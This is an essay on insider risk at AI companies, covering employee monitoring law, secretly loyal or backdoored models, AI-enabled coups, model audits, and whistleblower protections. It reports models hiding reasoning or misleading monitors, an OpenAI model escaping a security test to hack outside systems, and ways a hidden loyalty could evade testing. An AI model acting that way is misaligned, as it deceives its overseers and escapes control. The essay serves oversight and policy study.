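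The two results are compatible because the restaurant software checked for a few specific tricks that every waiter knew were wrong, while the employees in the experiment were under general observation. An AI company would probably do better to announce that it checks every transfer of model weights than to score its researchers' messages for disloyalty.

People also respond differently to the same checks. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin and colleagues studied a telephone fundraising company that paid staff for each pledge and phoned some donors back to see whether the pledges were real. The company secretly varied how many false claims it reported to the staff. Some employees cheated more when they seemed less likely to be caught, but many didn't. The difference was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

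None of this research concerned people planning a catastrophe, who may be harder to deter than a waiter who steals $20. The findings are more relevant to the burden monitoring places on the honest majority. If surveillance makes them resentful, they may be less willing to report a colleague, and the company would lose information that software cannot replace.

### What the law lets an employer watch

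Californian employers can generally read work email and record activity on company computers if they have told staff not to expect privacy there. State privacy law requires larger businesses to tell employees what personal information they collect and why, and lets employees ask for a copy. Employers may not demand passwords to personal social media accounts, or film in toilets and changing rooms. They also may not record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so OpenAI could put a camera in its meeting room but could not hide a microphone there.

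European employers have less freedom to monitor staff. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, they need a legal ground for monitoring, and an employee's consent rarely counts because a subordinate can't easily refuse. The monitoring must be necessary and proportionate, and employers that track staff systematically must usually assess the risks to them first. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU but can hear cases against every member state, decided in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that Romania's courts had failed to protect a man whose employer read his private messages on a work account. It said they should have asked whether he had been warned in advance and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

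The AI Act also prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI company in Europe therefore could not lawfully use software to look for signs of resentment in its developers' faces or voices. In Germany, an employer with an elected works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

These rules allow most of an insider-risk programme, since logs, access controls and two-person approval all concern the company's own systems. They give an employer much less access to employees' private lives, where some of the most telling signs may be. In the OpenAI case, the alleged requests for help building a recorder came from a chatbot account linked to the engineer's wife. Neither Californian nor European law gives an employer a general right to read such an account.

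## Hidden loyalties: when a company's leaders are the risk

Privacy law limits what employers can find out about their staff, but it does nothing about an employer who is planning the harm. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI becomes more broadly capable than people, a tiny group or even one person could use it to seize power, including in an established democracy. They have in mind heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officials.

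### A coup with few accomplices

Anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces officers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and his co-authors think AI could remove this protection, because a leader could give the work to machines that do not refuse. They describe three routes to power:

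| Route | What the leader does | What an inspection of the model might find |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone | Obedience to one person, which the leader may defend as the normal chain of command |
| Hidden loyalty | Has a concealed loyalty trained into a model that other people then rely on | The loyalty, if the inspectors look in the right place |
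| Exclusive access | Keeps the most capable model for a few people, who use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design | Nothing wrong with the model |

A hidden loyalty is the clearest case of rogue design, because it deceives the board, the customers and the government. A chief executive might have a few trusted engineers train a model to be secretly loyal to the executive while behaving normally in every safety test. The company then uses this model to write code and prepare data for its successor, which acquires the same loyalty. Eventually an army buys robots that run on a later model, and the robots obey their officers until the executive has a chance to take over. A small number of robots might be enough, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

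Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to forbid their models to help with a coup, enforce that rule, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If one supplier's robots turned against the government, robots from the other suppliers might still defend it. Most of these measures apply to models and institutions and do not require anyone to monitor individual developers.

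### The leader's own watchers

In a table of possible attackers, *AI Integrity* (2026) describes the insider as someone who is limited by their own access and expertise and faces prosecution if caught. These constraints are weaker for chief executives, who can grant themselves access, assign experts to a task and call the work confidential.

An insider-risk programme doesn't effectively monitor a company's leaders, because the security staff work for them. The software may log what the chief executive does, but someone has to read the alert and be willing to act on it. If an investigator reports the problem to a manager, that manager may be part of the plot.

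The programme could also help plotters identify anyone who suspects them. Suppose an engineer notices that a batch of training data is locked, searches for its origin, copies some documents and messages a board member about the confidential work. Monitoring software would flag this activity much as it would flag a thief's. A leader involved in the plot could then remove the engineer under a rule that everyone accepts.

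OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had given him a warning after he shared a memo about weak security with board members, and had later fired him over an alleged leak. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. The case did not involve a hidden loyalty, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. But a leader who really was using leak investigations to silence people would benefit from the same uncertainty.

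### How many people would have to know

Suppose a plot needs *k* people besides its leader, and each of them has an independent probability *r* of reporting it to someone who can stop it. The chance that nobody reports it is:

chance of secrecy = (1 − *r*)ᵏ

The table compares two made-up values of *r*. The lower one represents a company where staff are afraid that someone is reading their messages.

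| Accomplices needed | Secrecy if each has a 10% chance of reporting | Secrecy if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% |
| 1 | 90% | 95% |

A plot with 50 accomplices would almost certainly come out, while a plot with three would probably stay secret. Fear matters most in large plots, since halving *r*, each person's chance of reporting, makes a 50-person plot about 15 times as likely to stay secret. A real leader would also choose loyal accomplices, so *r* could be much lower than either value.

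AI now does much of the work that once required those people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude also "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. That share was less than 1 per cent in February 2026. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful job left for a human was to set the direction, so a plotter in that role would have needed no accomplices.

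Google appears to rely more on people. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the AI-written code. In October 2026, about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

That offers less protection against a small plot than it may seem to, because the human who steers a change could be the plotter. The 88 per cent figure measures how much help the AI needs, not how many people would have to keep a secret. A plotter could also choose the kinds of change that AI handles well. The review by other developers offers more protection if the reviewer is independent and understands what the change does.

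People check very little of what AI agents do while they work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity each week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about 0.0001 per cent of the agents' activity, or less. They worry mainly that an agent with bad goals could corrupt its successors, but a leader could exploit the same lack of review. Monitors designed to detect agents disobeying their instructions may miss an agent that faithfully follows a dishonest executive's instructions.

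The decisions that humans still make are mostly the biggest ones, such as whether to deploy a model, and senior staff make them. This is a sensible precaution against a rogue AI system, but it does not protect against a rogue chief executive, who may be the person making the decision.

These figures don't show how many people a plot would need today. It would require someone who knows how to make a loyalty survive later training and someone to approve the use of the chips. But the number of people needed is falling, which strengthens the first premise, that a few people could cause a catastrophe by design.

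Using AI agents instead of people has a mixed effect on the second premise, that preparations leave visible signs. A leader who recruits fewer people has fewer conversations that a colleague could overhear. However, an instruction to an AI agent usually leaves a transcript, while a spoken order to a trusted engineer may leave no record. If an independent person could read the transcripts, a plot carried out by agents might be easier to prove than one carried out by people.

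The agents might also refuse, if they were trained to reject any request to plant a hidden loyalty. But companies train some versions of their models without refusals, for research and testing, and a leader could use one of those. A leader could also divide the work into tasks that each look harmless on their own.

### Searching the model instead of watching its maker

An inspector can examine a finished model without knowing who might have corrupted it. This helps when the suspect is powerful, and it also makes false alarms less of a problem. A company has thousands of employees but releases only a few major models a year. If a test wrongly flagged one sound model in six, the rate at which the polygraph in the National Research Council's example flagged innocent people, inspectors would investigate perhaps one or two false alarms a year, and nobody would lose their reputation.

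In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such a search can succeed. They gave a model the secret aim of exploiting errors in a reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents describing these errors, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others it had only read about. They also trained it not to admit its aim.

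Four teams then had three days to investigate. They knew something was wrong with the model but not what. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious passages, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

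This result is encouraging, but there were only four teams, and differences in skill may explain part of it. The experiment was also easier than a real inspection because the teams knew there was something to find, the training data contained documents that described the hidden aim almost directly, and nobody at the company tried to obstruct them. A chief executive could withhold the training data and give inspectors only the kind of access the fourth team had.

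*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that simple hidden loyalties can already be trained into models with public weights so that this kind of questioning does not expose them. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, says that such loyalties vary in how often they are active, from a single trigger chosen by the attacker to a constant assessment of the situation. They also vary in how much freedom the model has, from one planned action to whatever it judges useful.

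A narrow trigger is difficult to find by testing. If a loyalty shows itself in a share *s* of situations, and an inspector tries *N* situations at random, then:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ

If a hidden loyalty appears in one situation in 1,000, then 3,000 tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If it appears in one situation in a billion, a million tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance. A loyalty that is active more often should be easier to catch, unless the model can distinguish tests from real use. The inspector also has to recognise the loyalty when it appears, and advice that slightly favours one person can look like an ordinary opinion.

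Inspecting the training data cannot rule out a hidden loyalty either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that data can pass screening and still make a model behave harmfully. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that adding clean data does not reliably remove the danger. Inspectors therefore need to examine the data, the weights and the model's behaviour, though passing all three checks would still not prove that the model has no hidden loyalty.

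Inspectors also have to make sure they are examining the right model, because a company could show them a clean version and deploy another. Someone independent should compare a digital fingerprint of the inspected weights with one taken from the machines in use. The inspectors would need to repeat this work for each new model, including those the company keeps for itself. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sees AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent progress. A corrupted internal model could therefore influence the next generation before any customer had used it.

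Even a perfect inspection would detect only hidden loyalties. It would not stop a company leader from keeping a model without one for private use, or a head of state from openly giving orders to an obedient robot army.

### A board, a risk team and shared logs

Dividing power inside a project could help with all three routes. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken control of the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks). She proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or block the training of larger models and their use inside the project. The board could demand reports from technical staff and would have the same access to data centres, information and people as contractors working there.

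The technical teams would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue before each major stage, such as the start of training, the first internal use of a model or any expansion of its access to other systems. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. To get this approval each time, the leader of a plot would have to deceive or recruit several more people.

Hastings-Woodhouse adds two teams. An internal audit team would check whether the project follows its own rules and whether its safety methods work. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of disaster at each stage but would not decide what to do about it. She separates estimating the risk from making the decision because people who want to go ahead may persuade themselves that the risk is low.

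Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run. Longer pauses would require approval from increasingly senior people, which limits the damage if a saboteur abuses the power. An immediate halt threatens a plotting leader more than a complaint would, because it takes effect before anyone can suppress it.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed these measures mainly to guard against accidents and misuse, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her scope. She says the project should plan for an "internal coup", which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. But in her scenario the president can order a shutdown and commands the military, so the plan would help little if the president were behind the coup.

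The board's formal independence may also fail in practice. One of her models for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump removed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said his removal was without cause and contrary to law.

A company's board can also lose a confrontation with its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dispute was not about a coup, and the employees may have been right, but the board could not make its decision last even though it had the formal authority to dismiss him. The employees had this much power because the company could not operate without them. As AI agents take over more of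 the work, a threat to resign will count for less, whether the staff are defending a chief executive or opposing one.

Board members may also depend on the company's AI for advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. A board that asks a disloyal model to summarise the safety evidence could approve the plot without realising it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing decision-makers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they reject. American airport security uses a similar method, projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether the screeners notice.

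Access to records may matter as much as votes. If the chief executive's staff control the only copy of the logs, they can delete the evidence. A tamper-evident log makes this much harder. Whenever the system adds an entry, it calculates a short fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to several recipients, such as the board, a government office and an outside auditor. If someone later edits or removes an entry, the fingerprints that follow no longer match the copies held elsewhere.

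This method can't reveal work that was never logged. The outside parties would also have to check that the recorded work accounts for all of the company's chips, and at least one of them would need permission to read the actual log entries. Companies may resist giving that access. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the most extensive independent assessment so far, which looked at how AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, left most of the decisive evidence out of its published version. A plan to verify how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Companies have legitimate secrets, but auditors can't check a company's leaders if they see only what those leaders approve.

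The White House accord also gives a role to board committees. The chief executive must not be able to appoint or dismiss the members of any such body, or withhold information from them.

### Whether the danger is speculative

There is no publicly known case of the head of an AI company building a hidden loyalty into a model. Sceptics can reasonably object that *AI-Enabled Coups* relies on four uncertain steps. The leader has to want power badly enough, the loyalty has to survive testing and retraining, an army has to give AI control of its weapons, and everyone else has to fail to respond. If each step independently had a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all four would be 0.16 per cent. But the steps are probably connected, because a leader who controls very capable AI would find several of them easier.

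Kwon and colleagues answer the charge that they are speculating partly with the experiments on models with public weights, which show that a basic version of the technique works. They also point to a leading model, already in public use, that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed it searching for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and had looked up what the company or Musk thought.

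The Grok case is weaker evidence than the experiments. Users could see the searches, so the habit was hardly secret, and nobody has shown that anyone planted it. But it shows that a widely used model can favour its owner's opinions, and that outsiders may be the ones who notice.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is more optimistic, arguing that defenders have structural advantages. He assumes that the developer does not know about the loyalty, which fits an attack by a spy or hacker well. But if the attacker runs the company, the attacker has any advantage that comes from controlling the data, weights and training machines.

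The timing is uncertain too. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson (2026) thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI can match human experts at AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude is not yet fully autonomous in any part of AI research that the company has measured. Pistillo and colleagues say that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. Those companies hope to succeed, which may bias their forecasts, but setting up an independent board or learning to audit a model could easily take that long.

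The uncertainty is a better argument against intrusive surveillance than against inspecting models. Reading thousands of employees' messages harms innocent people immediately, and may never reveal a plot by the person who ordered the surveillance. An audit for hidden loyalties would be useful even if every chief executive were honest, because a foreign agent or a resentful engineer could also plant a hidden loyalty.

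## Whistleblower laws and the White House accord

An auditor is much more likely to find a hidden loyalty if someone inside the company can say which model to examine. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Colleagues can understand the purpose of a piece of work, which monitoring software often can't detect. Governments can protect whistleblowers, and companies can hire auditors to look for problems nobody has reported. Both approaches depend on the fourth premise, that someone with authority acts in time.

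### What employees know about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Her article for the news site Axios draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that these were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

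The sources were anonymous, and the article does not say how many employees share their fears. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when this is costly.

The staff knew how these models behaved, while outsiders could not test them. Nobody in the article accuses a colleague of rogue design, but if a company's leaders built a hidden loyalty into a model they never released, an employee might be the only person able to report it.

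### Who uncovers fraud

Corporate fraud is a useful comparison because people commit it knowingly, and some of them control the records that would expose it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17 per cent of detections, auditors with 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American financial markets regulator, with 7 per cent.

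*Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases collected from the association's members around the world. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds. About half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly 22 per cent of all the frauds. Automated monitoring of transactions and data exposed about 5 per cent, and external audits 3 per cent.

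These figures suggest that a company would be unwise to rely on software and auditors alone. They do not show that monitoring works badly, because many of the organisations may not have used it, and nobody can count the frauds it deterred or those that went undetected. Fraud also tends to have victims who notice missing money, and customers and suppliers sent many of the tips, whereas a hidden loyalty might have no victims until it was too late.

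### Three laws compared

California has a whistleblower law specific to AI companies, and the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. A bill in the US Congress would protect AI workers nationwide.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Safety staff who report catastrophic risks; all employees who report breaches of the law | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and relatives who could suffer retaliation | Current and former employees and contractors |
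| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with a serious danger |
| To whom | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior | The employer or a public authority; in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |
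| Consequences of retaliation | A fine of up to $10,000, and possible damages and court orders | Penalties set by each member state | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applied to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Not yet law |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's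 or user's control.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, warns that this threshold is hard to calculate and could discourage people from coming forward. A risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, while New York protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person. SB 53 also leaves unclear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents. A court might include most of a company's information security staff, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks.

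A hidden loyalty would fit awkwardly within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but not those that a person directs it to commit. The law also forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, so an employee might do better to report a false statement. A chief executive who had secretly corrupted a model might well have approved one, and any employee could report it, not only the safety staff.

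Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with the company's officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. That exception would help if a report accused the chief executive, although the people who run the system might still answer to that executive.

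Companies that make false statements or break their own safety rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000, which a company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns about every ten and a half minutes. Employees can also sue. If they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

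According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty for companies from $10 million to $1 million. LawAI considers excluding contractors particularly serious because AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

The EU directive covers far more people, including those who help a whistleblower. Employees can report within the company or go straight to a public authority, which must normally tell them within three months what it has done. If nobody takes appropriate action, or the public is in imminent danger, employees may speak publicly. They can also write to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising general-purpose AI, which opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025.

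The directive protects people who report breaches of particular laws, but not those who report danger in general. The AI Act mainly regulates systems that companies put on the European market or use there, and it exempts AI used only for military purposes. A secret project at an American company might therefore fall outside the Act, and a German court could do little for an engineer who lost a job in San Francisco.

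The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill proposed in the U.S. Senate, would let people report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite an OpenAI model that broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

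Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. By June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no action beyond referral to a committee. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and her co-authors thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

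Federal legislation could also weaken state protections. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would protect whistleblowers but restrict state laws for three years. If Congress passed it, employees in California could gain some federal rights and lose some state ones, depending on the final wording.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems smarter than people. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

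1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after deployment. They also cover attempts by a model to break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

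The accord calls for checks on companies and models, not on individual developers, but these checks could still expose a developer, for instance if an auditor found that nobody had reviewed a change to the training data. The last two layers are the most useful against a dishonest chief executive because they give people outside management a reason to ask questions. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company would have a reason not to upset its client.

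The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the warnings reached people with the authority to act, but they did too little. A board committee might have been more receptive if someone had told it about the warnings.

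### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can demand information from companies whether or not they have signed an accord. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

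Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

Testimony can fill gaps in the documents, since an investigator can ask what an executive knew and when. But the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which is better suited to misleading promises to customers than to a secret model that no customer uses. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) had already noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this power was not designed for stopping dangerous AI.

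Witnesses who come forward voluntarily would also help the inquiry. A bipartisan bill introduced in October 2026 would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

### Why people keep quiet

Whistleblowers often suffer for speaking up. Of the employees Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

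Three workers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives then asked the company to protect whistleblowers. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals are evidence against self-policing.

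Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, partly because both accounts could describe the same act. An employee who wants to prove that a model is dangerous may have to show someone confidential test results. The company can call this a leak, and it does need rules against leaks. The laws are meant to distinguish whistleblowing from leaking by protecting disclosures to particular people. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so an employee who took the same concerns to Axios instead of the Attorney General could not rely on it.

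Confidentiality agreements can silence people even after they leave a company. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, and the federal bill would stop employers from making people sign away their rights.

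A change in the law is less likely to overcome loyalty. Employees may like their colleagues, own shares in the company or believe that a scandal would help a more reckless competitor. Financial rewards can sometimes help. Under the American False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are often available, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

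None of the three AI laws requires a reward for whistleblowers. A reward would be hard to design because preventing a catastrophe doesn't produce money to share. A government could pay a fixed amount, but it would have to put a value on a disaster that never happened, and the payment might attract unfounded accusations.

### Reports that nobody acts on

A whistleblower needs someone to act on the report. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has created a danger without breaking the law, and the state's emergency office lacks clear power to make companies change what they do. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks either. An engineer could therefore report a dangerous project in line with SB 53, keep their job and still fail to stop it.

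As in the earlier example, let *r* be the chance that each of *k* accomplices reports a plot. If the authorities successfully act on a share *a* of the plots reported to them, then:

chance of stopping the plot = *a*(1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ)

If ten people know of a plot and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 65 per cent. If the authorities stop only one reported plot in five, the overall chance of stopping the plot is 13 per cent. Doubling each person's chance of reporting would raise that to only 18 per cent, while doubling the authorities' success rate would raise it to 26 per cent. Better protection for whistleblowers therefore helps much less without an agency that has technical experts and the power to intervene.

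The EU has stronger enforcement powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers only where the AI Act applies, and an investigation could still finish too late to prevent harm.

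From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports received from safety staff, which will provide some evidence about how the state's system works. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to report.

### How monitoring can deter whistleblowers

Closer monitoring of staff could make that fear worse. Some scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration had complained that it was approving unsafe medical devices. In 2010 the agency suspected them of leaking confidential information about devices and installed software on their computers that took screenshots every few seconds. It also collected their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA*, a 2014 congressional report prepared for Grassley and Representative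 Darrell Issa, criticised the agency for failing to protect these communications.

An employer can also use its security staff to look for a whistleblower. In 2016 Jes Staley, chief executive of the British bank Barclays, asked its security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior employee. They didn't succeed, and regulators later fined him £642,430. AI companies keep detailed logs of who opened which file, so they might identify the author of such a letter much more easily.

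Monitoring can catch some plots that colleagues miss, so a company has to compare the gain with the loss. Suppose that fear of surveillance reduces each person's chance of reporting a plot from *r* to *q*. To leave the overall chance of discovery unchanged, monitoring must independently catch at least this share of plots:

break-even share = 1 − ((1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*))ᵏ

The table uses the same invented values as the earlier example of a plot led by a chief executive, in which fear cuts each person's chance of reporting from 10 to 5 per cent.

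| People who know besides the leader | Share of plots that monitoring must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 50 | 93% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 1 | 5% |

Monitoring is more likely to be worthwhile against a small plot, because there are few potential whistleblowers to frighten. The case for monitoring therefore gets stronger as AI agents replace human accomplices. But if the chief executive is behind the plot and controls the monitoring, it may catch nothing, and any reports it deters make discovery less likely. Nobody has measured how much surveillance reduces reporting at AI companies, and careful rules might make the effect much smaller than in this example.

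Monitoring only specific acts, such as copying model weights, would probably frighten fewer people. A company could also pay an outside organisation to receive reports, so that staff could write from their own devices without appearing in the company's logs. A clear rule would need to ban security staff from trying to identify who wrote a report. A draft treaty would go further and offer whistleblowers asylum.

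Some thieves would claim to be whistleblowers. Linwei Ding, for instance, told Google that he had uploaded its files to keep a record of his work. A regulator could make such excuses less believable by letting employees describe the evidence and then demanding the files from the company. Honest employees would not have to take anything home, but the regulator would have to act before the company's leaders could destroy the files.

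## Scientists watched because of their nationality

Governments that fear spies sometimes narrow the search by watching people with ties to a rival country. The US Justice Department's China Initiative did this from 2018 to 2022, investigating many scientists of Chinese descent. China now restricts foreign travel by some of its own AI researchers. Both governments wanted to stop secrets and talent from leaving, not to find rogue designers. Their programmes still help test the fifth premise, that watching prevents more harm than it does, especially since researchers have tried to measure the effects of the American one.

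### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to counter Chinese threats to national security, according to *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), a summary by the law firm Skadden. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said the threats extended to universities and research institutions as well as defence and intelligence targets.

The Justice Department never defined which cases belonged to its China Initiative, so outsiders had to compile their own lists. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had found 77 cases against 148 people, about 88 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, though many cases were still open. A programme that looks for ties to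 China will mostly find people who have them, so the 88 per cent figure does not show that people of Chinese heritage are more likely to steal secrets.

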